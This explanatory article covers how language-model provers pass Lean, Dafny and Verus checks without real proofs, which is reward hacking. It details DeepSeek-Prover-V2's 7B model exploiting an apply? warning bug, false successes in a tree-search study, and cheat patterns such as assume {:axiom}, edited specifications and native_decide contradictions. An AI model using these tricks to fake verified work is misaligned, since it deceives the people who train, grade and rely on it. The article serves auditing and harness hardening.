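# How language models pass formal verification without proving what was asked

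## What a proof checker certifies and what the surrounding harness must check

Formal verification uses a program called a proof checker to accept or reject a proof. The proof may concern a mathematical statement or the claim that another program meets its specification. The author writes it in a formal language, where every statement has one exact meaning. Work on language models often uses Lean, a proof language popular with mathematicians; Dafny, a programming language with a verifier built into its compiler; and Verus, a verifier for programs in the general-purpose language Rust.

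AI developers use these tools both to grade models and to train them. Code is usually graded by running tests, which try a program on only some inputs. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program verifier decides whether the program meets its specification for every input. An accepted proof should therefore be correct.

Language models have passed formal verification with work that did not prove what their users asked for. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend. To understand how it happens, one has to know what a proof checker examines and what it leaves to the harness, the software that supplies the task, runs the checker, reads its output and records success or reward.

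### From a Lean file to a checked theorem

In Lean a statement is a type, and a proof of it is a term of that type, much as 7 is a term of the type of natural numbers. Checking a proof comes down to checking that a term has the type its author gave for it. Hardly anyone writes such terms by hand. Users write tactics, short commands that construct the term for them:

```lean
theorem add_swap (m n : Nat) : m + n = n + m := by
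  omega
```

The first line states that m + n equals n + m for all natural numbers, and `omega`, a tactic for simple arithmetic, finds the proof.

*Elaboration and Compilation*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, describes what happens next. A parser turns the file's text into a syntax tree. Elaboration expands any shorthand and translates the tree into Lean's core type theory, a much smaller language in which everything is explicit. `omega` runs during this stage and produces a proof term. The kernel, the small core of Lean, then checks the term against the formal statement. If the check succeeds, Lean adds the theorem to the environment, which *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, defines as a map from names to declarations. Later theorems can then cite `add_swap` by name. At the end of the file, Lean saves the additions in an `.olean` file so that other files can import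 them.

Because of this division, most of Lean does not have to be correct. A tactic may be badly written, but its output still goes to the kernel, which only checks terms. According to the Lean manual, bugs in tactics therefore do not threaten the soundness of the system. Programmers have also rewritten the kernel independently in Rust and in Lean itself, so that one implementation can check another.

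Lean processes a file one command at a time, and a command can introduce new notation or syntax that changes how Lean reads the next one. The kernel receives only the elaborated statement, so a theorem's meaning depends on everything above it in the file and everything the file imports. A file can also run its own programs while Lean processes it. According to the Lean manual, such a program could deliberately put an unchecked declaration into the environment. For that reason, a separate tool, lean4checker, can replay the stored declarations through the kernel.

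### Sorry, axioms and the command that lists them

The kernel checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises. It cannot check whether the premises are true. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and any user may declare one. Lean's *Axioms* warns of the extreme case, an axiom that is itself false. Two lines are enough to show the effect:

```lean
axiom bad : False
theorem wrong_sum : 1 + 1 = 3 := bad.elim
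```

The first line postulates, as an axiom, a proof of a false proposition. Every proposition follows from a false one, including 1 + 1 = 3, so the kernel correctly accepts the second line.

A milder device is `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. People who write long proofs often lay out the main steps first and put `sorry` where the details will go. The file compiles with a warning. Benchmarks also pose problems this way, giving the model a theorem whose proof is `sorry` and asking it to supply a real one. Lean fills the gap with an axiom named `sorryAx`, whose type is so general that it can prove anything.

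The warning appears at the declaration that contains the gap, which need not be the theorem of interest:

```lean
theorem helper : 2 = 5 := sorry
theorem result : 5 = 2 := helper.symm
#print axioms result
```

The proof of `result` is itself complete: it takes `helper` and swaps the two sides. In an editor, Lean puts its double check mark beside such a theorem because the kernel has accepted a proof of it from the current declarations. The command `#print axioms` exposes the gap by checking all the theorem's direct and indirect dependencies, and here it reports `sorryAx`.

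For an ordinary mathematical theorem, `#print axioms` reports at most three axioms. `propext` makes equivalent propositions equal, `Classical.choice` picks an element from any nonempty type, and `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal in the quotient. The Lean page on validating proofs calls these three benign. Any other name in the output is worth checking. It may be `sorryAx`, an axiom the file's author added, or a record that the tactic `native_decide` settled a step by running compiled code.

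According to the same page, how much checking is needed beyond this command depends on whether the proof's author is honest. An honest author may make mistakes but is trying to produce a valid proof, while a malicious one writes code to mislead the user or exploit bugs. The page places unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. For this category it recommends comparator, a stricter tool that also checks that the submitted theorem matches a trusted copy of the task.

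### Dafny and Verus: obligations for a solver

Dafny and Verus start from a program and its specification. The specification consists mainly of preconditions (`requires`), which a caller must guarantee before a routine runs, and postconditions (`ensures`), which the routine must guarantee when it ends. The verifier works out the proof obligations, which are the logical conditions that must hold for the program to meet its specification. It passes them to an SMT solver, a program that searches for a proof or a counterexample in a logic with arithmetic and data structures. According to the Dafny reference manual, Dafny uses an intermediate tool, Boogie, and typically the solver Z3.

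The solver often needs help, usually because of loops. Ma and colleagues describe a method that searches an array for a value x and returns the position i where it first occurs, or the array's length if x is absent. One postcondition states that no element before position i equals x. The verifier does not run the loop and cannot infer what the earlier iterations have established. The program's author therefore writes a loop invariant, which states here that every element before the current position differs from x. This creates three obligations. The invariant must hold before the first iteration, which is trivial because there are no earlier elements; each iteration must preserve it; and it must imply the postcondition when the method returns. Other obligations concern array bounds and termination.

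Such invariants are proof annotations, as are intermediate assertions and lemma calls. These annotations guide the verifier and don't change what the program does when it runs. *Verus* presents a tool for Rust in which programmers write both specifications and proofs in Rust itself.

Dafny saves a great deal of labor compared with Lean but requires more trust. Lean produces an explicit proof term that a small program can recheck, whereas a normal Dafny run ends with the solver's answer, which no small kernel checks.

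Dafny also checks each method separately, relying only on the specifications of the others. When it verifies a caller of `Sort`, it assumes that `Sort` meets its postconditions, because it checks the body of `Sort` separately. If `Sort` has no body, the verifier accepts it without warning. The compiler would report an error, but a harness that only runs the verifier never compiles the program.

### What acceptance means

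Suppose a proof checker accepts an artifact p, either a proof or an annotated program, for a formal statement S. Let A be the axioms and assumptions that p uses, and let T be the trusted code base, meaning all the software whose correctness the accepted proof depends on. Acceptance means that if T worked correctly, p establishes that S follows from A, written A ⊢ S. For Lean, T is mainly the kernel, while for Dafny it includes the translation into proof obligations, Boogie and the solver.

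A proof checker's acceptance does not establish that the assumptions in A are true, or that the statement S expresses what the user had in mind. The Dafny tutorial gives the same caveat when it explains that Dafny proves the code matches its annotations "(assuming they are correct, of course!)".

The gap is wider still for a model's benchmark score. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) trace such a score through five steps. Someone chooses an informal problem, someone translates it into a Lean statement, a model writes a proof, the kernel checks it, and the harness turns the verdicts into a number. Only the kernel's check carries mathematical certainty, and it can't detect a mistranslated problem or a loophole in how the harness reads the result.

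### A worked example: the larger of two numbers

A small Dafny task is enough to show where things can go wrong. The method `Max` takes two integers and should return the larger. An honest solution looks like this:

```dafny
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (r: int)
  ensures r >= a
  ensures r >= b
  ensures r == a || r == b
{
  if a >= b { r := a; } else { r := b; }
}
```

The body has two paths and the function has three postconditions, so there are six conditions to prove. On the second path, for example, a < b and r = b, so r >= a, and the other two postconditions are immediate. The solver needs no annotations. The three postconditions fully determine the result, because it must be one of the two inputs and neither input can exceed it.

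Now keep the specification and replace the body:

```dafny
{
  r := 0;
  assume {:axiom} r >= a && r >= b && (r == a || r == b);
}
```

The second line is an assumption statement, which makes the verifier accept a condition without proof. All three postconditions follow immediately from it, so Dafny accepts a method that returns 0 when asked for the larger of 3 and 5. Assumption statements let a programmer work on one part of a proof while another is unfinished, and Dafny prints a warning for each as a reminder. Adding the attribute `{:axiom}` suppresses the warning and means that the programmer takes responsibility for the truth of the condition. This convention is sensible among people, but the attribute means very little when a model under training writes it.

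Another way to pass is to leave the proof alone and edit the specification. The next file drops the last clause and returns |a| + |b|, the sum of the two absolute values:

```dafny
function Abs(x: int): int { if x < 0 then -x else x }

method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (r: int)
  ensures r >= a
  ensures r >= b
{
  r := Abs(a) + Abs(b);
}
```

The proof is sound and relies on no unproved assumptions. Since |b| is never negative, |a| + |b| is at least |a|, which is at least a, and the same goes for b. But the method now returns 8 for `Max(3, 5)`. It is right only when one input is zero and the other is not negative, so a poorly chosen test such as `Max(0, 5)` would not catch the error. A model could also tamper with the preconditions. With `requires a >= b` added, the body `r := a` satisfies all three original clauses, and the method no longer has to handle inputs where b is larger.

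Finally, suppose that the author of the task forgot the last clause. The model receives a specification with two postconditions and returns it unchanged, with |a| + |b| as the body. The resulting file is identical to the one above. Dafny accepts it and cannot distinguish the two cases, because they differ only in what the harness sent out. Comparing the returned specification with the original reveals a clause the model deleted, but not one the author left out.

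People easily make omissions of this kind. In a published answer to this exercise, *Exercise 0 from Microsoft's Dafny tutorial*, jbranchaud (2013) specified only that the result is at least `a` and at least `b`, although the code returned the right number. *Setup & Installation*, a beginners' course sheet, includes an absolute value exercise with two postconditions, `y >= 0` and `y == x || y == -x`, and the placeholder body `y := 0`. Without the second postcondition, the placeholder would already verify.

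### Four ways to a false success

The definition of acceptance had four parts besides the user's intention: the artifact, the statement S, the assumptions A and the trusted code base T. The `Max` files had errors in A, where an assumption was used in place of a proof, and in S, which the model replaced in one case and the task's author got wrong in the other. The remaining part to examine is T.

Faults in the tools have no natural `Max` example, because any program can serve as the example once a verifier reports an unproved obligation as proved. Before Lean 4.20.0, a bug involving the `apply?` tactic let some proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 appear successful although they had never passed the ordinary kernel check. It seems reasonable to count harness mistakes as tool faults too, because the effect on the score is the same whether the checker returns a wrong result or the harness misreads a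 correct one.

| Way to a false success | In the `Max` task | In Lean | What the harness can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserted proof | An `assume` supplies the postconditions | `sorry`, or an added axiom | List every assumption behind the result |
| Changed statement | The model deletes a clause | A restated theorem, or new notation that alters its meaning | Compare the returned statement with the original |
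| Weak or vacuous statement | The task lacks a clause from the start | A translation that drops part of the problem, or contradictory hypotheses | Review the statement before use and search for trivial solutions |
| Tool fault | The verifier passes an unproved obligation | A declaration that never went through the kernel | Update the tools and run a second, independent checker |

A weak specification is one that an unintended program or a trivial proof can satisfy, like the two-clause `Max`. A vacuous statement is worse because its hypotheses contradict one another, so any conclusion follows. If a method requires both a > b and b > a, no caller can meet the requirement, and the verifier will accept any body. Real contradictions are less obvious. In *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, a paper from Amazon, a Dafny function `Find` is specified to return a position strictly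 between two bounds, and the calling method passes the bounds 0 and 1. No integer lies strictly between them, so after the call the verifier accepts an assertion that some element of the list [42, 43] equals 45.

Weak and vacuous statements also differ from the rest because the model may have done nothing wrong in answering the question it received. The score is still misleading, and the definition of reward hacking given above depends on the designer's intention, not the model's.

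The checks in the last column are less automatic than they look. By default, Dafny does not return a success code when it issues warnings, so a plain `assume` would normally stand out, but the option `--allow-warnings` removes this protection and `{:axiom}` bypasses it. The command `dafny audit` lists assumption statements, missing bodies and declarations that the verifier is set to skip. It exits with code 0, the conventional sign of success, even when it finds some, so a harness that checks only exit codes would miss them. The Verus guide recommends a "cheat checker" for proofs written by language models. It notes that searching the added text for words such as `assume` and `admit` finds the simplest cases, but that precise detection of a changed specification requires a parser.

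### Acceptance as a reward and as a filter

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, the harness gives each attempt a numerical reward, and a training algorithm makes highly rewarded attempts more likely. With a proof checker, the simplest reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Many training methods then compare each attempt with the average for the same task. If all eight attempts at a hard proof fail, every reward equals the average of 0 and the model learns nothing, a difficulty that Ma and colleagues stress. If seven honest attempts fail and the checker accepts an eighth because it uses an assumption statement, the average is 1/8. The cheating attempt is 7/8 above the average and each honest one is 1/8 below it, so training makes the cheat more likely and the honest attempts less likely, though some of them may have been one step short of a proof. The effect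 is strongest on tasks the model cannot yet solve, which are also the tasks where, according to the Verus guide, models cheat a lot even without such training.

Developers also use acceptance as a filter on training data. They let a model attempt a large set of problems, keep the solutions that the checker accepts, and train the same model or a later one to imitate them, without using a reward. A file that passes only because it uses `assume {:axiom}` then enters the training set unlabeled, alongside genuine proofs.

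## DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the proofs Lean never checked

In April 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, two language models that write proofs in Lean. The larger model has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the smaller one has 7 billion. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* that the larger model solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of Lean versions of problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for North American undergraduates. The two earlier systems in their comparison had solved seven and eight.

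DeepSeek used Lean's acceptance of proofs to train its models as well as to score them. It first used acceptance to filter training data over several rounds, and then as a reward of 1 or 0 in reinforcement learning, where the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems at a time. It ran the evaluation with Lean 4.9.0, released the previous July, in the testing environment of its earlier prover.

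The 7B model surprised its developers by solving 23 PutnamBench problems when it wrote proofs directly, without first reasoning in words. The large model had failed on 13 of these, so the two models' combined total rose to 62. With written reasoning the small model solved only 11, although reasoning helped it on every other benchmark in the paper. Ren and colleagues noticed that the small model often used `Cardinal.toNat` and `Cardinal.natCast_inj`, two library items about the sizes of sets, which the large model's proofs lacked. They took this for a technique the small model had learned in training, described it under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", and printed two of the proofs in Appendix B.

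### A reader's doubt

Jiang (2025) announced the record on April 30 in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a thread on the Lean community's Zulip forum. George Tsoukalas, who maintains the PutnamBench leaderboard, soon asked DeepSeek for the proofs so he could validate them. The next day Wang Jingting, who had tried the 7B model at home, pointed out that both proofs in Appendix B contained the tactic `apply?` and that everything else they proved seemed trivial. Jason Rute, a researcher in the field, agreed that the proofs looked wrong because they ignored most of the problem's assumptions. He worried that a faulty harness had inflated all of DeepSeek's numbers.

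`apply?` is a search command used while writing a proof. It searches the library for theorems that might apply to the current goal. If one of them settles the goal, the proof is complete. Otherwise, `apply?` lists suggestions and closes the goal with a hidden `sorry`, which spares the user an error message about an unfinished step. A finished proof should not contain `apply?`. Searching the file for the word `sorry` will not find the gap, but Lean's warning normally reveals it.

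The first attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's result gave conflicting outcomes. Marco Dos Santos ran one of the two appendix proofs through another harness, the Kimina Lean Server, which accepted it only if `sorry` was allowed. Pietro Monticone tested both proofs in Lean 4.9.0 and found them incomplete. Auguste Poiroux then checked all the proofs DeepSeek had published for miniF2F, a set of 488 problems mostly at the level of school competitions, and at first found nothing wrong. Monticone pointed him to one that contained `apply?`. It was meant to show that if n nonnegative numbers have product 1, their sum is at least n. Recent versions of Lean warned that this proof used `sorry`, but 4.9.0 printed only the suggestions from `apply?`.

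People proposed several explanations that evening. One was that the warning had been lost among the hundreds of suggestions. Another was that the REPL, the program through which a harness feeds code to Lean, had dropped it. Thomas Zhu, who had suspected the REPL, ran DeepSeek's solutions without it in a fresh Lean 4.9.0 project. The warning was still missing, so the fault was in Lean.

### How the theorem disappeared

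Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, took the problem to Lean's developers on May 2. Kim Morrison, one of them, cut the example down to three lines:

```lean
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type _
  apply?
```

Lean 4.9.0 processed this "proof" of a false proposition without printing an error or a warning. The second line matters because of universes, the numbered levels into which Lean sorts types so that no type can contain itself. The type of natural numbers belongs to `Type 0`, which belongs to `Type 1`, and so on. The underscore leaves the level open, so Lean makes it a parameter of the theorem. The statement `False` has no such parameter, and Lean does not allow a proof to add one.

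Zhu traced what happened next through Lean's source code:

1. `apply?` found nothing that settled the goal, so it inserted a *synthetic* `sorry`. Lean uses these as stand-ins for faulty pieces of a proof so that it can carry on with the rest. Any code that creates one is supposed to report an error first, but `apply?` did not.
2. Lean checked the universe levels and found the extra parameter, which is an error.
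3. The message for this error contained the synthetic `sorry`. Lean suppresses such messages, because they are normally side effects of an error that the user has already seen. Here the user had seen none.
4. The error still stopped Lean from processing the theorem any further. Lean therefore never sent the theorem to the kernel and never added it to the environment.
5. The warning about `sorry` belongs to the step that Lean had now skipped, so it did not appear either.

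Both conditions are necessary. If `apply?` fails in a proof with no universe problem, Lean 4.9.0 adds the theorem and prints the warning. If the proof has the universe problem but contains an ordinary `sorry` instead of a synthetic one, Lean reports the universe error.

The first proof in Appendix B has both. Problem A4 of the 2005 Putnam concerns an n × n matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are mutually orthogonal, which means that for any two different rows, the products of corresponding entries add up to 0. The task is to show that if some a rows and b columns meet only in 1s, then ab ≤ n. A short, correct proof adds up the a rows. Each row has squared length n, and orthogonality removes the cross terms, so the sum has squared length an. The sum has the entry a in each of the b columns, so its squared length is at least a²b. Therefore a²b ≤ an, and dividing by a gives ab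 ≤ n.

The 7B model's proof unpacks the hypotheses, notes that a ≤ n and b ≤ n, and then reaches the conclusion through this chain, slightly abridged:

```lean
calc
  a * b = Cardinal.toNat (a * b) := by simp  -- to a cardinal and back
  _ ≤ Cardinal.toNat n := by apply?          -- the whole problem
  _ = n := by simp                           -- back again
```

A cardinal is the size of a set, and `Cardinal.toNat` turns a finite one into a natural number. The first and last lines only convert numbers to cardinals and back, so the middle line, where the proof uses `apply?`, restates the original inequality. The proof never uses orthogonality. The conversions caused the universe problem, because each universe has its own cardinals and nothing in the proof determines the universe level. The same three lines would fit almost any claim about natural numbers. Rute wrote them out for the claim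 that any two natural numbers are equal.

### Three proofs and two repairs

Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three proofs that depended on the fault: the one for miniF2F and the two from the 7B model for PutnamBench. The second PutnamBench proof is slightly less certain because Zhu could not run it as printed, apparently because its indentation was garbled in the paper. It does show the same combination of cardinals and `apply?`.

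The problem affected few of the miniF2F proofs. DeepSeek had published 439, 217 for the test half and 222 for the validation half, and Deming Xu searched their text and found `apply?` in only one. Other members of the forum then ran `#print axioms` on each theorem. For the false proof, the command in Lean 4.9.0 reported that no theorem of that name existed, instead of listing `sorryAx` as one might expect. One other proof failed at first on some laptops, only because Lean needed almost 18 gigabytes of memory to check it.

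Lean 4.13.0 had already fixed the form of the bug that DeepSeek's proofs relied on. In that release, the developers postponed the universe check and let processing continue after an error, so the theorem reaches the environment and the warning appears. The fix seems to have been a by-product of other work, as nobody in the discussion knew of an earlier report. Zhu then found a variant, using a different kind of declaration, that still passed in the newest release, and Lean 4.20.0 fixed that too. Poiroux remarked that the discussion would never have taken place if DeepSeek had used Lean 4.15.0.

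Some users wanted `apply?` to stop closing goals it cannot settle. Patrick Massot objected to making Lean less pleasant for people for the sake of AI agents. *LeanTree* (2025) presents a proof-search tool for Lean that simply bans `apply?` unless a user asks for it.

### What DeepSeek corrected

InfoQ (2025) quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research group Epoch AI, who wrote that the forum discussion suggested the PutnamBench proofs were "nonsense" and used an implicit `sorry`. That was true of the two printed examples, but they came from the small model, not the large one that achieved the headline score of 49.

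DeepSeek did not join the thread. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the project before leaving the company, explained that the earlier prover's harness relied on Lean's warning messages and that the new one probably did too. He had never seen `apply?` in the earlier model's proofs. Meanwhile, DeepSeek sent its 49 solutions to Tsoukalas, who checked them with SafeVerify, a tool that compares a submitted theorem with a reference copy of the statement, and reported on June 3 that all 49 had passed. But when he read the solutions against the original problems, he found that PutnamBench had misstated two of the problems, making them much too easy. DeepSeek's model received the corrected statements, and its official score fell to 47 out of 657 because of these errors rather than any use of `apply?`.

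DeepSeek revised its paper that summer. According to later posts in Jiang's thread, DeepSeek acknowledges in the new version that the 7B model used the fault to pass several PutnamBench problems, but says the behavior does not appear in the large model's outputs. The second claim is hard to reconcile with changes to the miniF2F results. DeepSeek removed the false proof from its published solutions, and one validation category in the table of problems solved by the large model went from 18 out of 18 to 17 out of 18. A forum member called GasStationManager concluded that the large model had written the proof, which seems right because there is no other obvious reason for the entry to change. DeepSeek's advertised test score of 88.9% did not depend on that proof.

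A later audit in *ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, supports the remaining miniF2F results. All 438 proofs passed with no axioms beyond the standard ones.

### Was it a soundness bug?

Rute at first called the fault a soundness bug, but Massot objected that the term has a precise meaning: a proof checker is unsound if its kernel accepts a proof of something false. Once the cause was clear, Morrison made the same distinction and called the fault a "user interface bug", in which Lean dropped an error message. A soundness bug would let other proofs use the false theorem, but when Morrison tried to cite `f` in a second proof, Lean reported that the name was unknown. Morrison also compared the fault to a file that redefines `theorem` to do nothing. Lean would process every "theorem" in that file without an error, but nobody would think it had proved them.

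Rute withdrew the word but was still worried. He argued that most people who use Lean never run an external check, and that a student could have used the same trick to cheat on an assignment. Zhu found that the editor showed no errors or warnings, and that Lean's build command reported success even with the option that makes it fail on warnings. lean4checker also reported success, because there was no stored declaration for it to replay. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, Rute (2025) calls lean4checker the gold standard in general but concedes that it would have missed these proofs.

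*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* describes a case from July 2026 that shows what the term "kernel soundness bug" normally covers. Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem in number theory, produced with the help of AI. It contained no `sorry`. The kernel accepted it because of an error in how it handled nested inductive types, such as a tree whose branches are stored in a list of trees. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of `False`, and the developers had a fix ready within an hour of his report. Checking whether the theorem was in the environment would not have revealed the error, because the kernel itself had accepted a falsehood.

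Massot and Morrison were therefore right about the word, and the distinction matters because a soundness bug would require users to repair or replace the kernel. Here the kernel worked correctly, but DeepSeek's harness treated the absence of an error as acceptance. The harness could have caught all three proofs by looking up each finished theorem by name in Lean. SafeVerify does this for every expected theorem, and when GasStationManager ran it on the miniF2F solutions, it reported the false one as missing. Rute's objection still holds for anyone choosing a harness, because the fault got past the checks that people were actually using.

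### A learned trick or a lucky output?

People also disagreed about whether the model had learned to exploit the bug. Rute told DeepSeek, "Your model learned" that combining `apply?` with a jump between universes would hide the `sorry`. GasStationManager added in a reply that any model trained by reinforcement learning would do the same, because such proofs earn the same reward as correct ones. Others suspected chance, since a prover that writes thousands of proofs will eventually produce one that the harness wrongly accepts and reports as a solution.

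This would take little luck. The 7B model made up to 1,024 attempts at each of the 649 PutnamBench problems that worked with Lean 4.9.0, or about 665,000 in all. Nobody has established that all 13 of its extra solutions were false, but if they were, 13 accidents on different problems would account for them, or one in roughly 51,000 attempts. A list of accepted proofs is therefore very weak evidence of how often a model writes the pattern.

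Rute himself gave the best argument against the idea that the model had learned to exploit `apply?`. If it had discovered a way to prove anything, he asked, why did it not use `apply?` everywhere? Only one of the 439 miniF2F proofs contained it, and the small model still failed on more than 600 PutnamBench problems. Leni Aniva replied that training had perhaps not gone on long enough for the habit to take over. That is possible, but the same explanation would fit almost any frequency of `apply?`.

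Zhu was skeptical at first and thought it a coincidence that the universe problem and `apply?` occurred together. He changed his mind when he understood the role of the cardinals. The fault needs both the universe problem and `apply?`, and the cardinals have no mathematical purpose in the 2005 problem. Ren and colleagues had also described the small model as using cardinals *frequently*, which fits poorly with a rare accident. *LeanTree* offers the same explanation for the puzzle in DeepSeek's paper: the small model may have beaten the large one on these problems because only the small one had learned the exploit.

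Determining whether the model learned the combination or hit on it by luck would require counting how often it appears in all of the model's attempts, including rejected ones, at several points during training. A rising rate would suggest learning, and a low, steady rate would suggest luck. A second training run, identical except that its harness rejects these proofs, would be a better test. If the combination became common only in the run that rewarded it, the reward would be the cause. It would also help to know how often the model introduces cardinals on problems that don't involve counting.

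The two explanations are compatible, because the model learns to imitate lucky outputs that the harness accepts during training. The exploit also appeared when the 7B model answered without written reasoning, a mode that DeepSeek trained largely on accepted proofs. The habit may therefore have come from those proofs rather than from reinforcement learning, which the paper's heading suggests as the source. The large model has only one known case, which luck is enough to explain.

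### An audit of proofs found by tree search

Better evidence on the small model came in August 2026 from *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026), which tested a way to get more out of existing provers without training them further. The method is a form of Monte Carlo tree search in which each branch is a proof plan in ordinary language. At each step, the model suggests four ways to continue the plan and writes several complete Lean proofs for each. A suggestion's reward is the share of its proofs that pass, plus a score between 0 and 1 from a model that judges the plan. The search gives more of its limited number of attempts to branches with a high average reward, but still tries those it has visited little.

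The harness counted a proof as passing if it compiled and the word `sorry` did not occur in it. Vamshi and Yang then ran `#print axioms` on every proof that had passed, from three models on four benchmarks, and threw out those that depended on `sorryAx`. They found such proofs only from DeepSeek's 7B model and only on PutnamBench, where the audit changed the results a good deal:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit | Removed |
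|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 11 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 19 |

Before the audit, going from 32 to 128 independent attempts seemed to solve five more problems, but only one of the five solutions was real. Tree search still beat independent attempts after the audit, by 25 to 10 at the larger budget, though it also produced more false proofs, 19 against 8. At 128 attempts, the audit removed similar shares of the two methods' solutions, 43% for tree search and 44% for independent attempts. This gives little support to the idea that tree search favors false proofs because a false success raises the reward of its branch and draws further attempts there. At 32 attempts the shares were 41% and 31%, but the figure for independent attempts rests on only four false proofs. Vamshi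 and Yang, who ran each PutnamBench test once, do not attribute the false proofs to the search procedure.

These proofs passed in a slightly different way from those of 2025. The study used Lean 4.15.0, in which the theorem does enter the environment and `#print axioms` does list `sorryAx`. In the forum's tests, this version also printed the usual warning, so a harness that read Lean's messages should have rejected the proofs. A search of the source text for `sorry` would have missed them because they use `apply?` instead.

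The comparison between models also bears on whether the small model had learned the trick. The other two provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a 7-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover, are about the same size and went through the same harness, but the audit found no cases from either. If the harness had only been picking out accidents that any prover makes, some of theirs should have turned up too. DeepSeek's model could not have learned the habit during the search, because its parameters stayed fixed throughout, so it already had the habit when DeepSeek released it. The trick did not work everywhere. On one set of 200 physics problems, the model wrote the suspicious pattern for a single problem, and none of those attempts compiled.

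## Compiled evaluation and added axioms in Lean

DeepSeek's false proofs never reached the kernel. In other cases the kernel checks a proof correctly, but the result deserves less trust than usual because it depends on something besides the kernel and the three standard axioms, such as Lean's compiler or an axiom that the model, the benchmark or a library has put in scope.

### One claim, two tactics

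The square of a whole number always leaves remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 4. For the numbers below 10, Lean can settle this by trying every case:

```lean
theorem squares : ∀ n < 10, n * n % 4 < 2 := by decide
theorem squares' : ∀ n < 10, n * n % 4 < 2 := by native_decide
```

Both tactics need a decidable goal, one for which Lean has a procedure that computes whether it is true. `decide` evaluates the procedure by unfolding definitions step by step, and the kernel repeats the evaluation when it checks the proof. `squares` therefore needs no axiom beyond the standard ones. However, `decide` is slow because the kernel was built to check proofs rather than to compute quickly.

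`native_decide` compiles the procedure to machine code and runs it. According to Lean's documentation, if the answer is true, the tactic adds that result as an axiom. The kernel accepts `squares'` because of that axiom, without doing the calculation itself.

The axiom shows up in the output of `#print axioms`, but its name depends on the version. Up to Lean 4.28.0, all uses of the tactic relied on one general axiom, that compiled code returns the right value. It appeared as `Lean.ofReduceBool`, and the Lean manual also gives the name `Lean.trustCompiler`. From version 4.29.0 on, Lean adds a separate axiom for each computation, with `_native` in its name, so a reader can see exactly which facts rest on compiled code. However, a harness that looks only for `Lean.ofReduceBool` will miss these newer axioms.

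A list of permitted axioms avoids that problem. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026), which proposes Lean certificates for conclusions about patents, requires `decide` instead of `native_decide`. Its verifier must reject `Lean.ofReduceBool` and any other axiom outside the standard three, so the check still works if the axiom's name changes.

### When the kernel and the compiler disagree

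Lean lets programmers replace a function's compiled code with a faster version, for example one written in C. The kernel still uses the original definition when it checks proofs, and Lean doesn't check that the two agree.

Suppose for some input a, the definition of a function f gives f(a) = x, while the compiled code returns a different value y. The kernel can prove f(a) = x by unfolding the definition, and `native_decide` can add an axiom stating that f(a) = y. Together these give x = y, which is false, so any theorem can then be proved.

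Users can attach their own replacements, so anyone can deliberately use `native_decide` to prove a falsehood. Mario Carneiro, the developer of an independent Lean checker, said that even some of the replacements in Lean's own core were inconsistent with their definitions. He called the compiler "unsound by design" in *Trusting native_decide*, a thread begun by Voss (2025).

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which presents a very short Lean "proof" of the theorem. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove the theorem, and Anthropic had formalized it in 13 million lines. Trail of Bits found the fault that makes this "proof" possible while using the language model GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review.

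The fault was in a low-level function that extracts part of a string. When given a position extremely far past the end, the function's definition returned the empty string, but its compiled code returned the whole original string. Ordinary evaluation could therefore prove that the result was empty, while `native_decide` added an axiom stating that it was not empty. This contradiction was used to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean's editor showed its usual check marks beside the proof.

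Lean's developers fixed the fault in two stages. About three hours after the report, they merged a fix for a memory-safety problem in the compiled function. Five days after the report, another change removed the remaining mismatch between the definition and the compiled code. The fault affected every stable release up to 4.33.1, and the correction is in the first release candidate for 4.34.0.

Trail of Bits stresses that the kernel was sound throughout. `#print axioms` listed the three standard axioms and a fourth, `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`, where `flt` is the name of the theorem. A harness that checked only for errors and `sorry` would have accepted the proof, but one with a list of permitted axioms would have rejected it without needing any check specific to strings.

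### Should a prover be allowed to use it?

Some proofs written by language models use `native_decide`. *A more robust RL pipeline?* (GasStationManager, May 2025) describes running SafeVerify, which permits only the standard axioms, on the miniF2F solutions published for Kimina-Prover. Eleven solutions failed because they used `native_decide`, and the rest passed. In the one example discussed in detail, the model had used the tactic to count the elements of a small set.

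By December, Claude Opus 4.5 and Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, were known to write such proofs too. GasStationManager (2025), in *Automated verification of native_decide*, considered most of these uses benign and proposed checking them by having an AI agent look for another proof of the same goal without `native_decide`. The agent eventually succeeded on every proof in the trial, which covered Aristotle's solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a few of Kimina's. When the agent finds a replacement, the ordinary kernel check establishes the goal. A failed search would be inconclusive, because the agent might have missed a proof that exists.

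These proofs therefore differ from the `apply?` proofs. The models relied on software that the harness was not meant to trust, but neither thread reports a model proving a false statement this way.

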